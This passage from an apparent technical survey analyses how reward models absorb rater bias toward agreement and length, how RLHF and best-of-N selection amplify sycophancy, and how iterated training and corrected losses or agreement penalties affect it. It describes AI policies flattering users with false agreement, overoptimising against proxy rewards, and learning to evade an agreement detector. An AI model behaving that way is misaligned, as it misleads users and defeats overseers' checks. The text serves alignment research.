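The theorem also assumes that every label is correct, so the shortcut fails on the exceptions, and more training can in principle reduce the model's reliance on it. Biased raters, however, choose responses partly because of agreement, so more training on their labels does not correct the model's reliance on it.

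### Random errors are learned late, but systematic errors need not be

In 2017, Arpit and co-authors trained networks on data in which some of the labels were random. The networks first learned the patterns in the clean labels and only later memorised the wrong ones, so accuracy on clean test data rose and then fell. In 2020, Liu and co-authors proved that the same two stages occur in linear models with many features. They built on this with early-learning regularisation, a method that keeps a network close to its earlier predictions. If reward models behave this way, stopping early should avoid most of the harm from bad labels.

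This works only if the errors have no learnable pattern. The average update at zero weights shows why:

| Labels from | Initial growth of quality | Initial growth of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free raters | 0.231 | 0 |
| Error-free raters, with 10% of labels flipped at random | 0.185 | 0 |
| Raters who also favour agreement | 0.220 | 0.098 |

Randomly flipping labels at a rate of ε multiplies the initial update by 1 − 2ε without changing its direction. A flipped label contradicts most of the labels on similar pairs, so a network has to use details specific to that pair to fit it, which takes longer.

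Labels that raters gave because an answer was agreeable push the reward model in the same direction, so they reinforce one another from the first training step. SGD treats them like any other consistent pattern. The model may still learn some systematic errors late, as it does with agreement at a scale of 0.5, but the delay comes from the feature being weak or hard to extract, not from the labels being wrong.

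In a related argument, Pan and colleagues consider a label that is wrong with probability ρ. The expected loss on that example is (1 − ρ) times the loss on the true label plus ρ times the loss on wrong labels. Where ρ is high, the errors dominate the gradient. If the errors are systematic, the network learns the rule behind them, even when it sees every pair only once and so cannot improve its loss by memorising individual labels. Pan and colleagues describe the outcome as memorising noise, which is misleading for systematic errors.

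### What repeated passes do

A second pass through the data repeats the same recorded winner for every pair, even if raters would split 60 to 40 on it. If the model is large enough to fit every label, the loss has no finite minimiser, and the score gaps between winners and losers keep growing as training continues.

Suppose a pair has φ = (1, −1) and shares no features with any other pair. With a step size of 0.1 and one update per pass, the recorded winner's reward exceeds the loser's by about 0.8 after 10 passes, 2.9 after 100 and 5.3 after 1,000. The predicted probability of the recorded choice rises from 0.69 to 0.95 and then 0.995. These values are the same whatever share of raters would have made that choice.

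Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, show that a single label can make a reward model rank a worse answer above a better one. In their example, answer A has a true score of 1, while B and C each have 0. The dataset has 1,000 comparisons of A with B and one of A with C. C wins its comparison with probability 0.27, and if it does, training to completion puts C's score infinitely far above A's. They also prove that for any number of comparisons above 500, there is a problem with three answers in which the fitted model's excess loss on new labels is arbitrarily large with probability at least 0.09.

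Here the harm comes from chance. To see what repeated passes do to a systematic bias, we can add a feature unique to each pair to the linear model's quality and agreement features, so that it can fit any set of labels. Soudry and co-authors proved in 2018 that gradient descent then makes the weights grow without bound, while their direction approaches that of the smallest weights for which every chosen answer scores at least 1 higher than the rejected one.

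With many pairs, the shared part of this solution is an ordinary least-squares fit to labels coded as +1 and −1, and the private features make up the rest of each lead. In the worked example, least squares gives 0.440 for quality and 0.195 for agreement, so the agreement weight tends towards 44% of the quality weight, compared with 50% at the limit for fresh labels. The model keeps getting more confident, but the relative size of the bias hardly changes.

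Large reward models can deteriorate much sooner than these linear ones. *Command A* (2025), a report on Cohere's language model, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when reward models are trained on the same data a second time, and attributes it to memorisation. Cohere's engineers therefore made only one pass through the roughly 4 million samples in their first training stage.

A single pass can also reuse data. In OpenAI's InstructGPT project, raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, so every answer appeared in several comparisons. Ouyang and co-authors reported in 2022 that a single pass over the shuffled comparisons made the reward model overfit, which they solved by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together. Some teams use two passes, including Christian and colleagues, who trained only a small set of added parameters.

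Very consistent labels can also cause problems. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that on the pairs with the strongest preferences, the training loss fell rapidly to zero and the model learned surface patterns. Soft labels, which replace the target of 1 with a lower probability, significantly improved performance. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) lists predicted probabilities converging to 1 as a common failure of Bradley–Terry training, and adds a penalty that slows the growth of score gaps.

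Soft labels limit a reward model's confidence but do not change which answer it prefers. With a target of 0.9, training stops widening the reward gap between two answers at 2.2, but if the rater chose the wrong answer, the model still learns to give that answer the higher reward.

### Measurements of large reward models

The growth rates and ratios above come from linear models. For large networks, the field lacks a concise theory that predicts the overall course of training from individual updates, according to *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute. Researchers therefore have to measure what happens, and so far they have done so mostly for features other than agreement.

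In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied length by training reward models with 7 billion parameters on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions. Stack's labels come from upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD contains better and worse answers that a language model generated from different instructions.

| Dataset | Comparisons won by the longer answer | Accuracy of the reward model | Correlation between length and reward |
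|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The correlations compare answers to the same prompt. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites these results as evidence that reward models amplify a mild imbalance in the data. That is one possible reading, but a high correlation does not require a large weight on length. If a reward model had learned nothing but a slight preference for longer answers, its scores would correlate perfectly with length. The WebGPT model had both the highest correlation and the lowest accuracy, which fits a model that learned little besides length.

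Singhal and colleagues also recorded the gap between the two answers' scores on every training pair over several passes. Most gaps stayed close to zero. On most pairs with large gaps, the model favoured the longer answer, as it did in the overwhelming majority of its confident mistakes. The researchers suggest that a small set of easy, length-biased examples may dominate training.

This agrees with the theory of simple features, but Singhal and colleagues left out the first pass and averaged over the later ones, so their data cannot show whether the models learned length before anything else. Favoring length is also not always an error, since a longer answer may be more informative.

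Christian and colleagues trained two reward models, one based on a Llama language model and one on a Gemma language model, using the same settings and the same roughly 77,000 preferences. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and had each copy score every word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama model gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma model to words about relationships, such as "love".

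The gap between the two model families was widest at the start of training, narrowed over the first four checkpoints, and stabilised about a third of the way through without ever closing. In further runs on another dataset, the differences shrank with more data, and roughly 100,000 preferences were needed to remove most of the gap. Models based on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the other two after 100,000 preferences.

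This bias comes from pretraining, not from raters, so it shows how the starting weights can affect where training ends, which an example starting from zero weights cannot show. The starting point would not matter if the loss had a single minimiser and training ran long enough. The early plateau suggests that more steps on the same data would not have closed the gap. One possible explanation is that preference datasets contain few one-word answers of this kind, so the loss is nearly flat in the directions that affect them and training barely changes the original values.

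Wang and colleagues measured reward models at the end of training so that they could compute new weights for the training pairs. Their models, based on a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, correctly ranked 87.6% of RM-Bench pairs when the right answer was longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one. Accuracy was 70.6% when the styles matched and 42.4% when the wrong answer was longer or more heavily formatted, which means the models scored the wrong answer higher more often than not in that last group.

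A linear model would do the same if it learned style early and training stopped before it had fully learned correctness. It would also do so if raters cared more about style than correctness and training had converged. More training would help only in the first case, and final accuracy does not show which case applies.

Measurements taken throughout training could show when a reward model learns the bias. *DynaCF* (2026) describes a method that rewrites the chosen answer at each step without changing its meaning, then checks how much the current reward model's score gap between the chosen and rejected answers changes and whether its preference flips. It then gives less weight to pairs that depend on superficial features. A developer could instead vary whether an answer agrees with the user while keeping its accuracy fixed, and record when the reward model starts to favour agreement.

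## From a biased reward model to a more biased policy

Bias in a reward model's scores reaches users only through the policy, and optimisation can make the policy more biased than it was before. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, and ask whether optimisation raises the share of answers that endorse that belief.

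### How optimisation reweights answers

Training starts from a base policy π₀ and looks for the policy π that maximises

E_π[r(x, y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀),

the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from π₀. Here β is the strength of optimisation, not the smoothness of a loss as in earlier sections. A larger β weakens the penalty.

If training could choose any probabilities it liked, the best policy would be

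π_β(y | x) = π₀(y | x) e^{βr(x, y)} / Z,

where Z is the average of e^{βr} under the base policy and makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes (log Z − KL(π ‖ π_β))/β. Only the divergence depends on π, and it is zero exactly when π = π_β.

The optimal policy therefore keeps every answer the base policy could give and multiplies its probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, one of which agrees with the user, and the reward model scores the agreeing one 0.5 higher, which is the gap that training converges to for the raters in the worked example who gave agreement a weight of 0.5. Optimisation then multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by e^{0.5β}.

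| Agreement under the base policy | β = 1 | β = 4 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 88% | 99% |
| 10% | 15% | 45% | 94% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 6.9% | 60% |

The raters would choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. The policy in the first row, at β = 1, does the same, and at higher values of β the policy almost always chooses that answer. With an unbiased reward model, the policy would have stayed at 50%.

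The result changes if the agreeing answer is also the worse one. The same raters give quality a weight of 1, so the agreeing answer now scores 0.5 lower. Optimisation at β = 4 then reduces agreement from 50% to 12%, whereas an unbiased reward model would have reduced it to 2%. The bias therefore makes training less effective at removing sycophancy. Training would increase sycophancy here only if raters gave agreement more weight than quality, as raters with weights (1, 1.5) do.

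### The change in agreement as a covariance

Real prompts have many possible answers with different scores. Let A be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for any other, and write E₀ for an average under the base policy. The formula for π_β gives the new share of agreeing answers as E₀[A e^{βr}]/Z. Subtracting the old share, and using the fact that Z = E₀[e^{βr}], gives

change in agreement = (E₀[A e^{βr}] − E₀[A] E₀[e^{βr}])/Z = Cov₀(A, e^{βr})/Z.

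This is the first theorem of Shapira and colleagues. Agreement rises exactly when agreeing answers tend to have larger values of e^{βr} under the base policy. The same formula holds for any other bounded feature of an answer, such as length.

Because A takes only two values, the covariance simplifies further. If the base policy agrees with probability p, then

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

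where m₁ is the average of e^{βr} over agreeing answers and m₀ its average over the rest. In the two-answer example at β = 1, m₁ is 1.649, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.324, so the change is 0.25 × 0.649/1.324 = 0.122, which matches the rise from 50% to 62%.

A base policy confident of its own answer is practically immune to amplification only under weak optimisation, although the paper infers this immunity from the factor p(1 − p) without that restriction. In the bottom row of the table, the base policy agrees 1% of the time and p(1 − p) is about 0.01, yet agreement reaches 60% at β = 10 because the exponential in m₁ outweighs the small factor multiplying it.

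When β is small, e^{βr} is close to 1 + βr and Z is close to 1. The change in agreement is then approximately β Cov₀(A, r), or

β p(1 − p) × (mean score of agreeing answers − mean score of the others).

The difference in brackets is the mean reward gap, and its sign alone determines whether weak optimisation raises or lowers agreement. In the two-answer example, the approximation gives a rise of 12.5 percentage points at β = 1, where the exact rise is 12.2. At β = 4 it gives 50 points, where the exact rise is 38.

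Under strong optimisation, the sign of the mean gap can wrongly predict whether agreement will rise or fall. Shapira and colleagues give an example in which every agreeing answer scores 1, while a correcting answer usually scores 0 and occasionally scores much higher. Suppose a tenth of the correcting answers score 3 and the rest score 0. Their mean is 0.3, so the gap favours agreement. Starting from 50%, agreement rises to 55% at β = 0.5. As β increases further, the exponential gives more weight to the rare high scores, and agreement falls to 48% at β = 1 and 15% at β = 2.

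Swapping the two groups is more worrying for a developer. If a few agreeing answers have exceptionally high scores, agreement first falls to 45% and then climbs to 85% as optimisation increases. A developer who tests the policy after light optimisation might conclude that training reduces sycophancy.

### Best-of-N selection

A developer can also leave the policy's parameters unchanged and give the user the highest-scoring of N answers, which is called best-of-N selection.

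Let U(y) be the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than y. For y to win, the other N − 1 answers must all score lower, which happens with probability U(y)^{N−1} if ties are negligible, and y can occupy any of N positions. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of y by N U(y)^{N−1}, and the same algebra as before gives

change in agreement = N Cov₀(A, U^{N−1}).

This formula is exact, whereas π_β describes a training run that has reached the best possible policy.

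Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores. If every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, even by 0.001, the user receives a correction only when all N answers are corrections. A base policy that agrees 10% of the time then agrees 34% of the time under best-of-4 and 81% under best-of-16.

Variation in other qualities weakens the effect. Suppose the base policy agrees half the time, and the scores of agreeing and non-agreeing responses each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If agreeing responses score 0.5 higher on average, best-of-2 selection raises agreement from 50% to 57%. Without that variation, it would raise agreement to 75%.

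### Which choices by raters produce a reward gap

The mean reward gap comes from the labels. Only some comparisons matter for it directly, namely the mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the user. Shapira and colleagues summarise the raters' behaviour on these pairs in a mixed-pair bias statistic. For a Bradley–Terry reward model it is

B(x) = average over mixed pairs of log(P̃/(1 − P̃)),

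where P̃ is the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer. The average draws both answers from the base policy. In the two-answer example P̃ is 0.622, so B is 0.5.

Their fourth theorem states that if some set of scores can reproduce every choice probability, the mean reward gap is positive exactly when B is positive. The proof shows that the gap equals B. At the limit point, the score difference on each mixed pair equals the log-odds of P̃, so the average score difference, which is the gap, equals the average log-odds, which is B.

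B can be negative even when raters usually choose the agreeing answer. Log-odds have no lower limit, so a few agreeing answers that raters almost always reject can outweigh many that they narrowly prefer. Suppose that for four fifths of agreeing answers, raters choose the answer over any correction 70% of the time. The remaining fifth endorse something dangerous, and raters choose them only 2% of the time. Raters then choose the agreeing answer in 56% of mixed pairs, yet B is 0.8 × 0.847 − 0.2 × 3.892 = −0.10, and weak optimisation lowers agreement.

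The paper proves that the same reversal is possible however often agreeing answers win, but the construction becomes unrealistic when the majority is large. For agreeing answers to win 90% of mixed pairs and still have a negative gap, the rare bad ones would have to lose by odds of about 10¹⁹ to one. No dataset could show such odds, and a reward model trained on a finite number of labels would be unlikely to learn them. The counterexample matters in practice when agreeing answers win by a slim majority.

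A misspecified reward model can't match every choice probability, so B and the gap can differ. The fifth theorem bounds the difference. Let d be the average absolute error in the model's predicted probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose that all the true and predicted probabilities lie between c and 1 − c. Then

mean reward gap ≥ B − d/(c(1 − c)).

The divisor appears because log-odds change by at most 1/(c(1 − c)) times any change in the probability. With c = 0.1 and an average error of 0.03, the correction is 0.33, so a B of 0.5 guarantees a gap of at least 0.17. With an average error of 0.05, the correction is 0.56, which exceeds B, so the theorem no longer guarantees a gap. The theorem is therefore useful only for fairly accurate reward models or large biases.

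Shapira and colleagues also construct a case in which B is positive but the gap is negative because of misspecification. It has two agreeing answers and two correcting ones, and the raters' preferences form a cycle. They choose agreeing answer b over correction d 98% of the time, d over correction c 94% of the time, and c over b 64% of the time. The strong preference for b over d raises B to 0.316. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, and the best-fitting scores put the agreeing answers 0.066 below the correcting ones on average.

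Raters may favour a false answer that agrees with the user because they find it kinder or because they share the user's false belief. Based on the second explanation, the paper conjectures that reward models become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also label the answers, but it does not test this. A proper test would need to compare labels on the same pairs from people who wrote the prompts and people who did not.

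### Reward gaps in three public reward models

The theory doesn't establish how often reward gaps favour agreement in practice. Shapira and colleagues measured this with factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy test set. In one version of each prompt, the user tentatively suggests an answer. In another, the user challenges the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

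For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under an instruction to support the user's view and 64 under an instruction to be accurate and correct the user. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128. The agreeing answers had a higher mean score than the correcting ones on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, with no improvement in the larger ones, and slightly higher when the user challenged the model.

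The reward models favoured correction on the other 60 to 70% of prompts. The theory predicts that light optimisation against them makes sycophancy more common on some questions and less common on others, which may explain why Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of it rose and others fell. The count also includes some chance results, because a prompt with no real gap has an even chance of showing a positive one. With 64 answers in each group, the standard error of the gap is about 0.18 standard deviations of the scores.

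The second part of the experiment applied best-of-N selection to answers that a different language model wrote without instructions to agree or correct. As N grew, the share of agreeing answers rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative gap. This was partly expected, because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and selected the answers. But the test also shows that a gap measured on one model's instructed answers predicts how selection changes the share of agreeing answers among another model's uninstructed ones.

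A version of that second model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version before it. Comparing only these two checkpoints cannot separate the effect of a reward gap from that of everything else in the training.

The instructions are the main weakness of the gap measurements. An answer written to support the user is likely to sound warmer and more assured than one written to check facts, so a reward model may be responding to the tone. The researchers acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also fit the definition of sycophancy poorly. In one of the listed templates, the user suggests the correct answer, so preferring agreement is not an error. Another example asks for the model's favourite colour.

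The three reward models are small by commercial standards, and deployed ones may have different gaps. The theorems about labels, meanwhile, assume unlimited data, and the formula for π_β assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. Real runs may stop far short of it, as a later experiment on repeated training illustrates. (The paper also derives a penalty on agreement that would cancel the increase, but does not test it.)

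### When the policy chooses the next pairs

So far the policy has changed while the reward model stayed fixed. In practice, developers often repeat the procedure by collecting labels on the new policy's answers, retraining the reward model and optimising the policy again. The policy then influences which pairs the next reward model learns from.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of predictions that change the data they are tested on. In one example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. A model is performatively stable if it minimises the loss on the data that results from its own deployment, so retraining it on fresh data from that distribution returns the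 same parameters.

A stable model need not be the one with the lowest loss. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. X is +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θX, and the true probability is 0.5 + 0.1X + 0.2θX. On data produced under a model θ, the squared loss is lowest for a new model with parameter 0.1 + 0.2θ, so retraining from zero gives 0.1, 0.12, 0.124 and so on, approaching the stable value of 0.125. But the model with the lowest loss on its own data has θ = 0.167. It slightly overstates the coin's bias, which makes the coin more predictable and lowers the loss by more than the inaccuracy raises it.

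Retraining converges to a unique stable point if three conditions hold. The loss must be strongly convex with constant μ, its gradient must change by at most K times any change in the parameters or the data, and the data distribution D must shift by at most ε times any change in θ, with ε < μ/K. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εK/μ, because a change in θ moves the minimiser on the resulting data by at most εK/μ times as much.

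Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of these conditions is not met. In their simplest example, the outcome is 0 when the model's prediction is at least 0.5 and 1 when it is lower, so with retraining the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey, still gives the same three conditions for the guarantee.

The linear reward model does not meet these conditions because its loss is convex but not strongly convex. Adding a quadratic penalty would fix this, but sensitivity is a harder problem. In the two-answer example at β = 10, changing the reward gap from −0.2 to +0.2 raises agreement from 12% to 88%, so a small change in the reward model can greatly change the next round's answers. Stronger optimisation makes the loop more sensitive.

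Retraining may converge to a stable point that is still bad. If the loss is strongly convex and changes slowly with the data, all stable points lie close to the parameters with the lowest loss on the data they produce. Without the second assumption, this isn't guaranteed, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives problems in which retraining converges to the only stable point even though it has the highest such loss. Stability and lowest loss are also both defined using the labels that the developer collects, so a reward model can satisfy both while reproducing every error of its raters.

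### What repetition does to a biased reward model

The reward model in the worked example has the same limit point, (1, 0.5), whichever pairs the policy supplies, as long as those pairs determine both weights. The reward model therefore stops changing after the first round. If each round also restarts from the base policy, every round produces the same policy.

But if each round starts from the previous policy and penalises distance from it, the exponential factors multiply, so k rounds at strength β have the same effect as one round at strength kβ. With β = 1 and two equally good answers, agreement rises from 50% to 62%, 73%, 82% and 88% over four rounds, even though neither the reward model nor the raters get worse.

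The policy's drift also reduces the evidence that could correct it. If the policy writes both answers independently, 50% of pairs are mixed when it agrees half the time, 21% when it agrees 88% of the time, and 2% when it agrees 99% of the time. If a developer switched to error-free raters at the 99% stage and collected 82,000 pairs, only about 1,600 would contain any direct information about agreement.

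Misspecified reward models are less predictable because where they converge depends on the pairs they are trained on. In the earlier example of a reward model that could not represent agreement, the weight on quality rose with the share of pairs in which the better answer was also more agreeable. A policy that changes this share from round to round also changes what the next reward model learns.

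Developers can choose pairs more deliberately. *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a loop that sends raters the answers on which the reward model and the base policy disagree most, such as a high-scoring answer that the base policy would rarely write. This could find flattering answers that a sound base policy avoids. The raters must be free of the bias that produced the high scores, or the new labels will have the same bias.

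### A four-round experiment

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this kind with small models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human raters. In each round, it labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, a 70-million-parameter reward model learned from the labels, and a 410-million-parameter policy trained against the smaller reward model. The researchers then scored the policy's answers with the larger reward model.

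They were looking for overoptimisation, in which the policy's score from the small model keeps rising while its score from the large model stalls or falls. Overoptimisation was severe in the first round, and the large model's scores became negative once the policy had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round the two models agreed much more closely and the policy avoided this collapse, although some overoptimisation remained under every design. Gains mostly levelled off after three rounds.

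The two choices that mattered most were which labels to train the reward model on and which parameters to start the policy from in each round. Reward models trained on the labels from all rounds did better than those trained on only the latest labels or on a sample of the same size. Restarting the policy from its original parameters was the most reliable option. When each round continued from the previous policy, runs that had overoptimised early did not recover, and the average score from the large model was no higher than zero in rounds three and four.

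Wolf and colleagues treat their loop as a case of performative prediction. A reward model would be stable if the policy could optimise against it without making it inaccurate. They point out that the convergence theorem does not apply, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the policy that reinforcement learning finds. Of the two successful choices, pooling labels departs from the theorem's procedure, because the reward model no longer trains only on the latest policy's answers. The other, restarting the policy, helps to satisfy the theorem's assumptions by keeping those answers from depending on the whole history of earlier rounds.

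The runs also show how far a trained policy can be from the exact optimum. Their penalty of 0.0001 corresponds to β = 10,000. At that value, a gap of 0.5 would make the agreeing answer almost certain at the optimum, whatever the base policy in almost all cases. Because the penalty is so weak, the length of the run (6,000 steps) limits the policy much more than the penalty does.

Since the large model supplied both the labels and the final scores, the labels were correct by definition. The experiment shows that new rounds can repair a reward model's mistakes about answers it hasn't seen, but it doesn't test the effect of biased labels. If the large model had favoured agreement, a small model that learned to do the same would have counted as an improvement.

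## Remedies and the information each one needs

In the worked example, raters choose answers with a weight of 1 on quality and 0.5 on agreement with the user. A developer who cares only about quality would call the 0.5 a bias. Another developer might value agreement for its own sake, perhaps because the product is meant to encourage people, and would call the same raters error-free. Both collect labels with the same choice probabilities P̃, so SGD tends towards the same limit point for both, but that point is correct only for the second developer.

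No analysis of the labels can tell these two cases apart. The labels determine only the sum P̃ = P* + δ, so any standard P* fits them if the rest counts as rater error. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this in 2018, for an observer who sees everything an agent does and tries to infer what it wants. Behaviour depends on both the agent's goals and its skill in pursuing them, and many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour. Preferring the simplest combination does not help, because some absurd ones are about as simple as the true one, such as perfect rationality paired with the sole goal of doing exactly what the agent did.

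Every remedy therefore needs information from outside the labels. That information may be the rate of random flips, the direction of the bias, a few labels known to be correct, or evidence that raters judge better under other conditions.

### A known rate of random flips

Natarajan and co-authors showed in 2013 how to correct a loss for random flips that occur with a known probability ε. If ℓ(1) and ℓ(0) are the losses for the two possible labels, the corrected loss for a recorded label y is

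ℓ̂(y) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(y) − εℓ(1 − y)]/(1 − 2ε).

Suppose the correct label is y. The rater records y with probability 1 − ε and 1 − y with probability ε, so the average corrected loss is (1 − ε)ℓ̂(y) + εℓ̂(1 − y). The terms in ℓ(1 − y) cancel, and the coefficient of ℓ(y) is ((1 − ε)² − ε²)/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1. The gradient of the corrected loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the intended loss's gradient.

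For the Bradley–Terry loss, the correction replaces each label y with ŷ = (y − ε)/(1 − 2ε), so the gradient becomes (σ(Δ_θ) − ŷ)∇Δ_θ. At ε = 0.1, the labels 1 and 0 become 1.125 and −0.125. If error-free raters would choose an answer 80% of the time, flips at this rate lower that rate to 74%, and the corrected labels average (0.74 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.8, which matches the error-free rate.

Stretching the labels multiplies their variance by 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 100 at ε = 0.45. Even without this correction, flips multiply the number of labels needed for close pairs by the same factor.

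The stretched labels also make repeated passes over the data more dangerous. No predicted probability can reach 1.125, so if a large network sees the same label repeatedly, the gradient never shrinks below 0.125 and the score gap grows steadily. With ordinary labels, the gradient shrinks as the gap grows, which slows the growth.

The correction requires the right value of ε. Assuming a flip rate of 0.2 in the example above gives (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9 instead of 0.8. The correction also doesn't change the result for the pair on which biased raters split evenly, since (0.5 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) is 0.5 for every ε. On other pairs, it makes a systematic bias worse. If two answers are equally good and raters choose the agreeing one 62% of the time, a needless correction for ε = 0.1 raises the learned gap from 0.50 to 0.63.

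The same correction works without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the formula for the optimal policy so that (1/β) log(π/π₀) serves as the score, then fits the policy directly with the Bradley–Terry loss. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes robust DPO, a version that builds an unbiased loss from noisy labels but requires the developer to know the flip rate beforehand.

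Developers know the flip rate when they flip the labels themselves. Survey researchers have used this method, called randomised response, since the 1960s to protect people who answer sensitive questions. When a rater's device flips each label with probability 0.1 before sending it, a recorded vote is nine times as likely if the rater chose that answer as if they chose the other, so nobody can be sure how the rater voted. Differential privacy bounds this factor, which is (1 − ε)/ε for flip rate ε. Reducing it from 9 to 2.7 requires a flip rate of 0.27 and, for close pairs, about 4.7 times as many labels as with no flips. The flips protect only the vote, and the prompt and the answers remain visible. The corrected loss has the same limit point as the ordinary loss on the unflipped labels, so any bias in those labels remains.

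### Losses that do not need the flip rate

A loss ℓ(z) is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is the same constant for every z, where z is the chosen answer's lead in score. One example is the sigmoid loss σ(−z), for which the constant is 1. Random flips turn its average into

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + ε(1 − ℓ(z)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z).

Flips at a rate below 0.5 therefore shift and shrink the loss but never change which of two reward models has the lower loss, so the developer does not need to know ε.

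In exchange, the loss is no longer convex and the model no longer learns how strongly raters prefer an answer. If raters choose the first answer with probability P̃, the average sigmoid loss on the pair is P̃ − (2P̃ − 1)σ(Δ). This is lowest when the reward gap in favor of the majority's choice is as large as possible, whether the raters split 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. Nishimori and colleagues prove that if a reward model ranks every pair correctly, the optimal policy under it still improves on the reference policy, but they do not show by how much.

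A flexible reward model trained this way ranks each pair as most raters do, as it would with the Bradley–Terry loss. If raters give quality a weight of 1 and agreement a weight of 1.5, the model therefore still favours the worse answer whenever the two conflict.

Nishimori and colleagues extend their result to raters who make more mistakes in one direction. If errors are more common when the first answer is better than when the second is, randomly swapping the order of the answers averages the two error rates. This works when raters favour one position, but not in their own example of an annotator who prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3's regardless of quality, because the annotator still prefers GPT-4's answer when the order changes.

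Suppose such annotators are wrong on 40% of the pairs where GPT-3's answer is better and right on all the others. A symmetric loss then gives the pairs where GPT-3's answer is better a weight of 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2 and the others a weight of 1. A reward model that can rank every pair correctly will still do so, but one that must get some pairs wrong will tend to get wrong those where GPT-3's answer is better.

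### A known direction of bias

A developer who knows that raters give agreement an extra weight of exactly 0.5 can correct for it by counting each vote for the more agreeable answer as e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61 of a vote. This lowers that answer's log-odds by 0.5 on every mixed pair and moves the limit point in the worked example from (1, 0.5) to (1, 0). Subtracting 0.5 from the scores of agreeing answers after training has the same effect.

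Usually the developer knows the direction but not the size. Shapira and colleagues avoid having to estimate the size by using the base policy as a reference. For a prompt in which the user holds a false belief, they look for the policy closest to the optimised policy π_β, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, that agrees with the user no more often than the base policy does. Their sixth theorem shows that this policy is the result of ordinary optimisation with a penalty λ* subtracted from the score of every agreeing answer, where

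λ* = max{0, (1/β) log(m₁/m₀)}.

As before, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^{βr} over agreeing answers and over the others. A penalty of λ multiplies m₁ by e^{−βλ}, so agreement stays at its original level when e^{−βλ}m₁ = m₀. Solving for λ gives the formula.

In the two-answer example, the agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher, so m₁/m₀ = e^{0.5β} and the penalty λ* is 0.5 at every β. With more varied scores, λ* depends on β. If every correction scores 1, a tenth of agreeing answers score 3 and the other agreeing answers score 0, λ* is zero at β = 0.5 but 0.86 at β = 2. A penalty chosen for light optimisation may therefore be too small for stronger optimisation.

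The penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but does not remove the raters' bias. In the worked example, when the agreeing answer is also the worse one, it scores lower and λ* is zero, so no penalty applies. Optimisation therefore still leaves more agreement than it would with an unbiased reward model. A base policy that is already sycophantic may also stay that way.

Applying the penalty requires judging whether each answer agrees with the user and whether the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues focus on detecting agreement, for which they suggest a language model as judge, a small trained classifier, or a linear probe (a linear classifier trained on a network's internal activations). They warn that an answer's stance is often implicit and that a policy can learn to exploit a detector's mistakes.

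Missed cases do more harm as optimisation increases. If a detector misses a fifth of the agreeing answers in the two-answer example, those answers do not receive the penalty of 0.5.

| Agreement after optimisation | β = 1 | β = 4 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 62% | 88% | 99% |
| Detector misses a fifth of agreeing answers | 53% | 69% | 97% |
| Perfect detector | 50% | 50% | 50% |

At β = 10 the penalty has almost no effect, because the policy has learned to agree in ways that the detector misses.

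Computing a separate coefficient for each prompt would take a lot of computation, and the coefficients might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all false-belief prompts, chosen to keep average agreement at its original level. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a linear probe's measure of agreement from the reward. That experiment supports this kind of penalty but did not test the formula for λ*.

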